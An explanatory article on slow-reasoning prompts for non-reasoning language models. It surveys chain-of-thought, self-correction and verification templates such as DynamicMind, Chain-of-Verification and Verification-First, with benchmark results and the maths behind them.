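# Slow-reasoning prompts for language models not trained to reason: how instructions to verify, refine and revisit a first answer work, and whether they add reasoning

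## Background: intuitive answers and models not trained to reason

A slow-reasoning prompt is a fixed instruction that directs a language model to deliberate over its first answer or revisit it. A typical one tells the model to check whether its answer is correct and explain why. Such prompts are mainly for non-reasoning models, which are language models, or modes of them, that have not been trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. A reasoning model has had that training, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones. The early slow-reasoning prompts date from 2022 and 2023, before any laboratory had released a reasoning model to the public.

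### One token at a time

A language model takes in a text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probability that this token comes next. The software around the model picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a question Q is therefore a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | Q) = P(y₁ | Q) × P(y₂ | Q, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | Q, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

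Each factor depends on all the tokens before it. The procedure never deletes a token, so if an early one is wrong, every later probability depends on that mistake.

This matters most when the answer comes before the explanation. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 model then behind ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether a senator from a given US state had attended a given college, or whether a chain of flights linked two cities. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time. When that first word was wrong, a false justification followed. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors (the product is 9,685). Yet in a fresh session, GPT-4 answered that 13 is not a factor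 of 9,677. Across all three types of question, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims as wrong when they were presented separately, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

The opening word was often wrong because a transformer, the network design behind these models, does a limited amount of computation per token. Zhang and colleagues point to theoretical results which imply, given standard conjectures in complexity theory, that primality testing and route-finding cannot be done in a single step once the inputs are large enough. The first word was therefore partly a guess. They also chose the questions to bring out this failure (every number was prime, and no such senator or route existed), so GPT-4's accuracy of 16.6% doesn't indicate how accurate it was on other questions.

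### Putting the working-out first

The natural remedy is to have the model write its steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the share of problems solved more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. In one control condition, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the needed equation, which gave it extra tokens without content. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as no chain of thought. The second result matters for slow-reasoning prompts because it means that text written after an answer doesn't help unless a new answer follows it.

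Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They put "Let's think step by step" directly after the "A:" that opens the reply, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself. This is an early case of prefill, which is text placed at the start of or inside the model's reply that the model must continue. They then used a second prompt to get the final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

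Reasoning models are trained to follow this practice. According to OpenAI's current documentation, its models generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of "reasoning tokens" before the visible response.

### Where non-reasoning models are still in use

In 2026, non-reasoning operation remains mostly as a setting. OpenAI lets developers choose a "reasoning effort", and the lowest value, "none", is for work where delay is critical and reasoning brings no benefit. OpenAI's examples are voice, fast information retrieval and classification. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept it either, so the option is disappearing from OpenAI's top models.

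Small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the other main group of models that answer without a thinking step. The two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B runs in non-thinking mode by default, according to Qwen's model card. Larger open models are often hybrids, in which one set of parameters serves both modes and the user switches between them. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation, thinking is on by default and users can turn it off with a setting.

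A hybrid model with its thinking turned off can still show some reasoning behavior, unlike a model that never learned to reason. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B in its no-think mode still produced the word "wait" 646 times and scored 82.9%. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never produced it and scored 59.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that leftover reasoning explains the gap in scores. But it does mean that a slow-reasoning prompt may instruct a hybrid to do something it already does in part.

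### Fast and slow thinking as an analogy

The model card for DeepSeek's V4-Pro describes the non-thinking mode as giving "Fast, intuitive responses" and the thinking mode as "slower but more accurate". This vocabulary comes from psychology, where researchers often distinguish System 1, which is quick, automatic and reliant on mental shortcuts, from System 2, which is deliberate, effortful and less prone to bias. Daniel Kahneman popularized them as "fast" and "slow" thinking.

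The standard example is a puzzle from the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people are tempted to say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x is 0.05, or 5 cents.

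This description is only an analogy when applied to language models, though they also give hasty answers. No one has found a System 1 and a System 2 inside a model. The same token-by-token procedure produces both the hasty guess and the careful derivation, which differ in how much text comes before the answer. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, state that actual intuitions never occur as a mechanism in these systems. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most wrong answers to reasoning tasks were not the ones that human biases produce. Even GPT-3.5, the most human-like of the models tested in this respect, gave a biased answer of the human kind in only 21.7% of cases.

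### The puzzles put to successive OpenAI models

The best-known use of the analogy is an experiment by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. They gave 200 trick questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, and a few of the same questions to each of 455 people. Of the 200, 150 followed the three patterns of the cognitive reflection test. The other 50 were "semantic illusions", questions with a false assumption buried in them, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. (It was Noah.)

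The questions in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, a preprint by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), were all new. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the reader is tempted to say 40.

The earliest models mostly failed to make sense of the questions. Told that a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, and asked when the cave was half full, GPT-1 answered "a lot". Larger models understood enough to fall into the trap. The tempting wrong answer made up less than 5% of replies from the small early models, 21% from GPT-3-curie, and 70% to 90% from the GPT-3-davinci family, well above the human rate of 55%. (For the bats, GPT-3-davinci-003 answered 30 days. The right answer is 59.) With ChatGPT the pattern broke, as these figures from Hagendorff and colleagues show:

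| | Reflection test, right | Reflection test, tempting wrong answer | Semantic illusions, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

The style of the replies changed at the same time. GPT-3 had answered in a phrase, whereas 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's replies to the reflection test and 85% of ChatGPT-4's contained written steps. To test whether the steps were responsible, Hagendorff and colleagues tried having GPT-3 write out steps and having the ChatGPT models answer without them.

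They appended "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the questions for GPT-3-davinci-003, and every reply then contained working. Right answers rose from 5% to 28%, and the tempting answer fell from 80% to 29%. But other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%, so more than half of the replies that avoided the tempting answer were still wrong. The earlier version by Hagendorff and Fabi used "Let's think step by step" instead, with a smaller effect: 18% of answers were right and 70.7% were still the tempting one. On the semantic illusions, an instruction to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions tripled the right answers, from 18% to 54%, though it also reveals what kind of trick to look for, which would have helped a person too.

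Preventing the models from writing out steps had surprisingly little effect. When told to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation, ChatGPT-4 dropped from 95% to 88% on the reflection test, and ChatGPT-3.5 showed no significant change. Most of the improvement was therefore already present in the quick answers. GPT-3 could also improve after seeing two solved examples, which raised its accuracy on one of the three patterns from 2% to 92%. This involved no deliberation, since the right answer for that pattern is a number that appears in the question.

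Hagendorff and colleagues concede that ChatGPT may have seen enough puzzles like these in training to answer from memory. Newer evidence strengthens this concern. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

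Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered with no thinking mode enabled. They got 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, while people got 50.5% and 80.5%. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could recite much of the rest, and the better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to fail the altered version. A 2026 model answering quickly can thus go wrong because it sees a trick where there is none. A right answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in its original wording proves very little about any current model.

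### The puzzle of self-correction

All the instructions so far act before the model has answered. Many slow-reasoning prompts add an instruction after the first answer, and the model then checks or revises that answer in a second pass. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction when the second pass uses no outside information, whether from a tool, a person, another model or an answer key.

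The instruction to reconsider adds tokens, so on the second pass the model computes from a different text rather than looking back at how it reached its first answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. If someone asks a model which number it had picked and it replies "7", that reply does not establish that it had settled on 7 before the question came. By the same reasoning, a model's later account of why its first answer was wrong may be composed on the spot.

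Huang and colleagues argue that a second pass should not help if the model is well aligned and the original prompt is good, because the first answer should already be the best that the model and the decoding method can give. A request to review it adds no information about the problem and may lead the model away from a good answer. In their tests, accuracy often fell when models revised their answers without help.

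Two findings suggest that this argument is incomplete. First, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when given them in isolation, although Zhang and colleagues had helped it considerably by picking out the claim to check. Second, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined the probabilities behind wrong answers to trivia questions. They added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. The sum was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from nine instruction-tuned models, and this share grew with model size. In one case, the tokens that could begin "Saint Basil's Cathedral" together had about half the probability, but the single most probable token was "Mos", the start of "Moscow".

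The 47% figure overstates how often the right answer was available to the model. In roughly four-fifths of these cases, the first token fit the right answer but the rest of the reply was wrong. For example, "Adam" was followed by "Levine" instead of "Smith", but starting with "Adam" does not prove that the model was going to produce "Smith". In the clearer cases, which made up about 3% to 10% of all errors, the model produced a wrong first token despite giving the right answer substantial probability. These cases still show that a model's first answer is not always the one it gives the most weight. Every prompt of this kind raises the question of why a model did not give the correct answer first if it can correct itself without new information.

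## How a slow-reasoning template is put together

A slow-reasoning prompt can change an answer only through the text it adds, meaning the instruction and whatever the model writes in response. Templates differ in how much text they add and in whether a first answer exists before deliberation starts. The four templates below show the range: a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question), a sequence of three calls to the model, a script for an inner monologue, and a set of worked examples.

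### A system prompt that orders "System 2"

*DynamicMind* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses three system prompts for the same model. The fast prompt specifies "System 1 Thinking Mode", requires the first thought "based purely on gut feeling or your own knowledge" and forbids reasoning. The normal prompt is a single sentence about being a helpful assistant. The slow prompt specifies "System 2 Thinking Mode" and sets three kinds of rules. The model must break the question into the smallest useful steps, with one sub-problem each. It must explain each step in one to three sentences. After each step, it must check the logic and address any errors "in subsequent steps".

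That last phrase is there because the model cannot go back and delete a faulty step. The slow prompt never asks for a first answer, so all the checking happens on the way to the only answer the model gives. This makes it an elaborate version of "Let's think step by step", and the plain version is the natural thing to compare it with. The figures from Li and colleagues are averages over mathematics, everyday knowledge and two sets of academic questions:

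| | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Tokens per reply | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast prompt | 50.3% | 8 | 58.9% | 7 |
| Normal prompt | 62.0% | 116 | 76.3% | 134 |
| Slow prompt | 67.6% | 408 | 78.9% | 425 |
| Plain chain of thought | 61.9% | 268 | 79.1% | 295 |

The slow prompt scored 5.7 points higher than plain chain of thought on Llama and 0.2 points lower on Qwen, and used about 50% more tokens. In mathematics it scored about the same as the normal prompt (one point higher on Llama, half a point lower on Qwen), because the normal replies already contained some 400 tokens of working. On everyday knowledge, where the normal replies were only about ten tokens long, it added more than six points on both models. Plain chain of thought gave Qwen the same gain on these questions, so the rules about decomposition and checking added nothing for Qwen, though they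 seemed to help Llama.

Li and colleagues intended the slow prompt for only some questions. They trained a small classifier to choose among the three prompts, using accuracy divided by average tokens as the measure of a good choice. This measure strongly favors short replies. On Llama, the fast prompt scores 7.08 and the classifier's mixture of prompts scores 1.33, even though the mixture's accuracy is 12 percentage points higher.

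### A simpler task first, then its constraints

*Fast-Slow-Thinking* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three calls. Its example is a request to build a three-story villa in the countryside. In the first call, the model reduces this to "build a villa" and answers the reduced task. The second call supplies that answer and the missing constraints, and instructs the model to improve the answer until it meets them. The third call supplies the original task and the improved answer, and has the model check whether the answer meets the requirements, whether the intermediate steps are correct, and whether the given material supports every sentence. Each check ends with an instruction to fix whatever fails.

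The "fast" call answers a simpler question than the original. In the mathematics version, the template's example is a problem about how many apples Tom has left, which it simplifies to asking which data are relevant to that number. The model therefore starts by picking out the relevant facts before committing to an answer.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the GSM8K word problems was 73.3% without a template, 81.7% with "Let's think step by step" and 88.7% with the three calls. The gains were larger on tasks with many explicit requirements. When the model had to write a story containing 20 to 30 given words, the share of stories that used every word rose from 2% to 12%, and volunteers ranked the template's story best of six in 47.5% of cases. In essay scoring, agreement with the human scores (1 is perfect) rose from 0.232 to 0.679.

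Sun and colleagues also removed steps one at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K:

| Steps used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.50% |
| Simplified task only | 63.45% |
| Constraints step only | 78.10% |
| Both | 87.35% |
| Both, plus the final check | 90.05% |

Most of the improvement came from the steps before the final check, which is the only step that reviews a finished answer. How much the check added is uncertain. The estimate is 2.7 points, but it falls to 0.7 if the full template scored 88.05%, as the main results report for the same test. The check helped more in essay scoring, where it raised agreement from 0.492 to 0.583.

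In the comparison with "Let's think step by step", the template used three calls per problem and the baseline used one. Sun and colleagues also tested DynaThink, which votes among many answers. It beat their template on a harder mathematics set with two of the three models, but needed hundreds of calls per problem. They didn't test a simple vote among three answers, which would have used about as much compute as the template.

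### A monologue of prescribed doubt

Practitioners write these templates too. A well-known example is the "contemplator" prompt, which Maharshi-Pandya published in *"Contemplative reasoning" response style for LLMs like Claude and GPT-4o* and which was in circulation by January 2025. It describes an assistant that uses "extremely thorough, self-questioning reasoning". The model must write a monologue of at least 10,000 characters between one pair of tags and put its final answer between another. It must also question every assumption, explore dead ends and "frequently backtrack and revise". The prompt supplies phrases to use, such as "Wait, that doesn't seem right..."

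Maharshi's accompanying blog post, *Contemplative LLMs*, traces these parts to samples of reasoning that OpenAI published from o1, its first reasoning model. The prompt imitates the samples' short sentences, abandoned attempts and changes of direction. Maharshi argues that this could work because every token of the monologue becomes context for the final answer, and a phrase of doubt may lead the model to a better line of reasoning. The post also gives the counterargument that the prompt only mimics thinking, and that anything invented in the monologue will carry over into the answer. Maharshi reports no measurements, only an impression that the prompt helps with intermediate and difficult tasks, and advises against using it for questions like 2 + 2.

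The instructions about when to stop contradict one another. The model must always include a final answer, but must give one only if its reasoning "naturally converges". If it is uncertain, it should continue indefinitely. The closing reminder reads "The goal is to reach a conclusion, but to explore thoroughly", and commenters asked whether the word "not" was missing.

One commenter posted what a DeepSeek model wrote when given the prompt with no question attached. The model chose procrastination as its topic and listed possible causes, including willpower, habits, values, sleep and diet. More than a dozen times, it proposed a cause, compared it with an earlier one, judged them different, added the new one to the list and raised the possibility that the list was incomplete. This is a single output from an unusual input, but it contains all the signs of doubt that the prompt calls for, and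 the model never removed an item from the list.

### Worked examples of slow thinking

A template can also include examples of slow thinking instead of describing it. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, took three pieces of reasoning that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, had written for trivia questions, and put them in the prompts of three non-reasoning models of similar size. In a typical piece of this model's reasoning, on which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant, the model first suggests Denmark, then writes "Wait, maybe it's from another country", considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and returns to Denmark.

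The researchers were mainly interested in confidence. They had each model rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", where each step stands for a range of probabilities, and measured calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into groups B₁ … B_M by stated confidence and averages the gap within each group:

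ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

If a model claims 95% confidence for all its answers and 70% are right, the error is 0.25. Zero is perfect. With the examples in the prompt, the error fell for every model on both sets of questions, while accuracy went in both directions:

| Model and question set | Accuracy, without → with examples | Calibration error, without → with examples |
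|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 70.9% → 70.9% | 0.135 → 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, NonambigQA | 51.1% → 48.1% | 0.309 → 0.269 |
| GLM-4-32B, TriviaQA | 78.3% → 80.0% | 0.150 → 0.029 |
| GLM-4-32B, NonambigQA | 59.6% → 62.2% | 0.338 → 0.126 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B, TriviaQA | 72.8% → 70.8% | 0.118 → 0.096 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B, NonambigQA | 51.9% → 50.0% | 0.326 → 0.279 |

The "without" figures come from a version where the model answered in one turn and rated its confidence in the next. Yoon and colleagues also ran a one-turn version, which was mostly more accurate. Compared with that version, the examples no longer raised accuracy but lowered it in all six rows, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. They still reduced the calibration error in all six, which is useful because it helps a user tell which answers to check.

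To find which part of the reasoning improves calibration, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's own reasoning and had the model state its confidence again. On TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.042 with the full text. It rose to 0.063 without the passage in which the model assesses its confidence, to 0.109 without phrases like "I think" and "maybe", and to 0.161 without the alternatives and backtracking. This suggests that considering other answers matters more than sounding unsure, which counts against a template that dictates expressions of doubt. But the last edit left only text that supported the final answer, and reading such a one-sided case might well be enough to make a model overconfident.

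The improvement did not carry over reliably to smaller models and harder problems. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) used the method as a baseline on MATH, a set of competition problems, with six models of one to eight billion parameters. It measured confidence as the probability a model gave to "yes" when asked if its answer was correct. Qwen-3-8B's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 55.2%, and its calibration error fell from 0.196 to 0.134. Qwen-3-4B's accuracy dropped from 40.7% to 28.0%, and its calibration error nearly tripled. Across the six models, accuracy rose in one and calibration error fell in four.

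Several features of this test may have made the examples less effective. The examples were about trivia, while the test problems were mathematical, and replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, which is short for slow thinking. One of the three examples is also wrong as printed. It asks which film River Phoenix was making when he died and gives the answer "Hartford Film Company".

### The choices a template's author makes

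The four templates differ on six points, some of which their authors may not have considered as choices:

| | DynamicMind, slow prompt | Fast-Slow-Thinking | Contemplator | Slow-thinking examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before deliberating? | No | Only to a simplified task | No | No |
| Model calls | One | Three | One | One, or two with a confidence rating |
| What the checking can draw on | All earlier steps | The previous call's answer, with its working | The whole monologue | All earlier reasoning |
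| Wording | Neutral | Neutral | Suspicious | Doubt shown by example |
| Keeping an answer | Implied | Implied in the final check | Discouraged | Shown by example |
| What ends it | The model finishes, or 4,096 tokens | The third call | "Natural" convergence | The model commits to an answer |

**Committing first.** *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) isolates this choice with two prompts, one that requires the reasoning before the numerical answer and one that requires the answer first. Answering first can lead the model to justify its answer after the fact, as Zhang and colleagues observed. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that forcing the conclusion first eliminated the benefit of a structured reasoning template on a car wash puzzle.

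The rule has exceptions. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), models had to label documents and point to the evidence. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it chose the label first, and the order made no significant difference for Gemini-1.5. These tasks depend more on reading than on calculation, so the working may have had little to contribute.

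An early answer can also be useful as a guess to investigate. In *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* (2026), a small model answers without reasoning, turns the guess into search queries, and then uses the retrieved text to look for mistakes in the guess. The second pass has new information, so this is not intrinsic self-correction.

A template can ask for everything in one reply or split the stages into separate calls. Separate calls let the prompt writer control what the model reads at each stage, but they cost more. Splitting the calls can also change the result by itself. In a test without slow thinking, Yoon and colleagues found that moving the confidence rating to a second turn lowered GLM-4's accuracy on NonambigQA from 64.0% to 59.6%.

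**What the second pass sees.** Write Q for the question, r₁ for the first working and a₁ for the first answer. The second answer a₂ can then come from three different distributions:

- P(a₂ | Q), a fresh attempt
- P(a₂ | Q, a₁), with the answer but not the working
- P(a₂ | Q, r₁, a₁), with both

A model that starts again from the question alone cannot copy a mistake from its first attempt, though it may well make the same mistake again. It also cannot build on anything the first attempt got right. *When to Think Deeply* (2026) uses this design. A controller inspects the fast answer and, if it predicts that slow reasoning would do better, the model starts again without seeing that answer. Including the first attempt's working in the prompt allows the model to find the faulty step, but it also makes the model reread the argument for the wrong answer.

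The wording of a review instruction can affect how often a model gives up a right answer. "Find the mistakes" presupposes that there are some, while "Check whether the answer meets the requirements" allows for the answer being right. In Fast-Slow-Thinking, the second call tells the model to improve the answer, but the final check tells it to make changes only where something fails, so it can keep the answer. Templates built around verification and refinement differ in a similar way: Verification-First has the model check a proposed answer before solving the problem, while Self-Refine has it criticize its own output and rewrite it.

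A template can stop after a fixed number of calls, which is predictable but ignores the problem's difficulty. It can instead stop when the model rates its answer as satisfactory, but this depends on the judgment that the template was meant to improve. A minimum length, as in the contemplator prompt, can require more text after the problem is solved.

### The bat and the ball in a composite template

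The bat-and-ball puzzle shows how these choices interact. The template below combines the common parts, and the replies are invented examples of what could go wrong.

1. *Answer at once, without reasoning.* The model writes "10 cents".
2. *Check whether this answer is right.* The model adds a $1.00 bat to a 10-cent ball, gets $1.10 and approves. **The answer survives because the check tested only one of the two conditions.** The difference between the prices is 90 cents, not the required dollar.
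3. *If it is wrong, say why and correct it.* After a false approval, this step does nothing. Suppose instead that the check did notice the 90 cents. The model raises the bat to $1.10, finds that the total is now $1.20, and lowers the bat to $1.00 to fix it. **The answer survives a correct criticism because the repair restores one condition by breaking the other.** Solving the equation would have handled both at once.
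4. *Wait.* This revisiting cue gives the model another chance, but the text now contains an answer and an argument in its favor. **The answer survives if the model repeats the same check in new words.** Reasoning models have a similar tendency: *First Try Matters* (2025) found that their reflections mostly confirmed the answer they already had.
5. *Give the final answer, keeping the first one if it passed.* **The answer survives here if the first check wrongly passed it.** It can even survive if the model has worked out 5 cents along the way but copies the earlier figure into its conclusion.

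A better second step would tell the model to check that the prices add up to $1.10 and that the bat costs exactly $1.00 more than the ball. An answer of ten cents fails the second check. But whoever writes that instruction has already worked out what a correct check requires. A fixed prompt is the same for every question, so it has to leave that part to the model.

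## The verification step: asking the model to check an answer

Templates differ in how fully they specify what the model should check. With some, the model only judges whether the answer is correct. In Chain-of-Verification, the model turns its answer into separate factual questions. Verification-First gives the model an answer, which can be arbitrary, to check before it tries to solve the problem.

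### Asking for a verdict

In the shortest kind of check, the model sees a question and an answer and replies with one word. A prompt in *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) tells the model to be "cold, conservative, strict and rigorous", to reply only "Correct" or "Incorrect", and to choose "Incorrect" if there is any doubt. A one-word reply leaves no room to write out reasoning, so the model is back to judging in a single step. Many verdict prompts therefore let it reason first.

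Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested verdicts of this longer kind with 37 models on nine sets of problems. They wanted to know how much accuracy would improve if a system kept sampling answers until the verifier approved one. Let p be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier approves, and f the share of wrong answers that it approves. Then the share of approved answers that are right is

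precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

and the verifier's gain is precision − p. The gain is positive only if t is greater than f. A verifier that approves everything gains nothing, even though its verdicts are right as often as the answers are.

A verifier can also be very accurate and still not be much use. Suppose only 5% of answers are right, and the verifier approves 98% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. About 95% of its verdicts are correct, but only about half of the answers it approves are right, because wrong answers are so much more common. This may help explain an older result in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024). Having the verifier reason first made some of its verdicts nearly perfect, but the full loop of answering and checking still did not perform like one with an error-free verifier.

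Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers, and the largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from checking themselves. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing, possibly because they already check as they go: phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% and 73% of their solutions, against 1–2% for the older families. (A phrase count can't show whether any real checking took place.)

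### Separate questions: Chain-of-Verification

Asking whether a whole answer is right invites the model to read it through and agree. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had the model check individual facts instead. Their example is a request for politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts a list, which includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg.
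2. It writes a question for each claim, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions. Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It writes a new list without them.

The third step has several versions, which differ in what the prompts include. In the joint version, one prompt produces both the questions and their answers, so the draft is still in the context and the model may repeat the draft's mistakes. The two-step version answers all the questions in a second prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. A final version adds a prompt for comparing each answer with the draft.

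Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these versions with Llama 65B, a 2023 model without instruction training, which they guided with worked examples. Precision here is the share of listed names that are right, and the biography score is the percentage of statements that an automatic fact-checker supports:

| | Wikidata lists, precision | Wikipedia categories, precision | Biographies, score | Facts per biography |
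|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | – | – | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft helped in every comparison, though each of the two list tests had fewer than 60 questions. Much of the improvement on lists came from deleting names. On Wikidata, the two-step version cut the wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the right ones by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small.

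Only about 17% of the names in the original Wikidata lists were right, yet the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Recalling where Clinton was born is easier than thinking of New York politicians, but the model could still often supply the fact that would have ruled a name out. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 reject its own false claims in a fresh session.

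The form of the question made a smaller difference. On the Wikipedia categories, open questions gave a precision of 0.22 and yes-or-no questions 0.19. A yes-or-no question has to contain the claim being checked, and in a few informal trials ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim whether or not it was true.

Asking separate questions can't supply knowledge the model lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that in specialized fields such as engineering, Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer because the same faulty memory produces both the draft and the check. The method also does worse on reasoning. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline on six sets of reasoning problems and reported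 that existing self-correction systems can make more answers wrong than they correct when the model must verify its own answers.

### Checking an arbitrary answer first

The checks described so far come after the model has given an answer. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, put the check at the start. Their prompt gives the model a question and a candidate answer, and tells it to verify the candidate first and then "think step by step to find the answer". The candidate doesn't have to be plausible or come from the model. Wu and Yao always supply "1" for mathematics and a random option for multiple-choice questions.

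The exact wording for mathematics presents 1 as the user's guess, describes it as possibly wrong, and ends by opening the answer with "If the answer 1 is correct,". This works as a prefill: the model has to continue that sentence, so it starts testing the candidate before it can start on a solution.

The bat-and-ball puzzle shows why a silly candidate answer might help. Suppose the ball costs $1. The bat costs $1.00 more, so it costs $2 and the total is $3, which contradicts the $1.10 in the question. The model has to use both conditions to reach this contradiction, and both are now in the text it continues from. It can then set up 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, where x is the price of the ball, and get 5 cents. A candidate of 10 cents is riskier because, if the model carelessly adds it to a $1.00 bat, the total is $1.10 and the wrong answer passes the check.

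A model can still answer wrongly after the collision, so Wu and Yao go too far in saying that the collision virtually guarantees the right answer. A model that misreads the bat's price as $1.00 will also reject a $1 ball, because the total comes to $2.00. It still hasn't written down that the prices differ by a dollar, and it may then subtract $1.00 from $1.10 and answer 10 cents.

### What the theorem needs

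Wu and Yao also offer a theorem. They treat a question as a set of conditions C* = {c₁, …, cₖ}. If S(cᵢ) is the set of answers that satisfy condition cᵢ, the right answers are those that satisfy all of them:

S* = S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₖ)

Ordinary chain of thought takes account of only some of the conditions, so it chooses from a larger set, S_CoT, which contains S*. Three assumptions connect the prompt to this picture:

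- The model has limited capacity. It attends to conspicuous conditions and misses implicit or complicated ones.
- Checking a candidate is easier for the model than finding the answer, and checking a wrong candidate brings out a condition that it violates.
- Once the model has written a condition down, the rest of its output respects it.

If the check brings out a condition cᵢ that the model would have missed, the set of possible answers shrinks to S_VF = S_CoT ∩ S(cᵢ). The theorem then states:

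S* ⊆ S_VF ⊆ S_CoT, and P(A_VF ∈ S*) ≥ P(A_CoT ∈ S*)

The first part follows from the assumptions. The second part, that the answer is at least as likely to be right, needs something more. Let p(a) be the probability that chain of thought gives the answer a. Suppose the check removes every answer that violates cᵢ and scales up the others in proportion, so that q(a) = p(a) / p(S_VF) for the answers that remain. Then

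q(S*) = p(S*) / p(S_VF) ≥ p(S*)

because p(S_VF) is at most 1. In this case the theorem holds.

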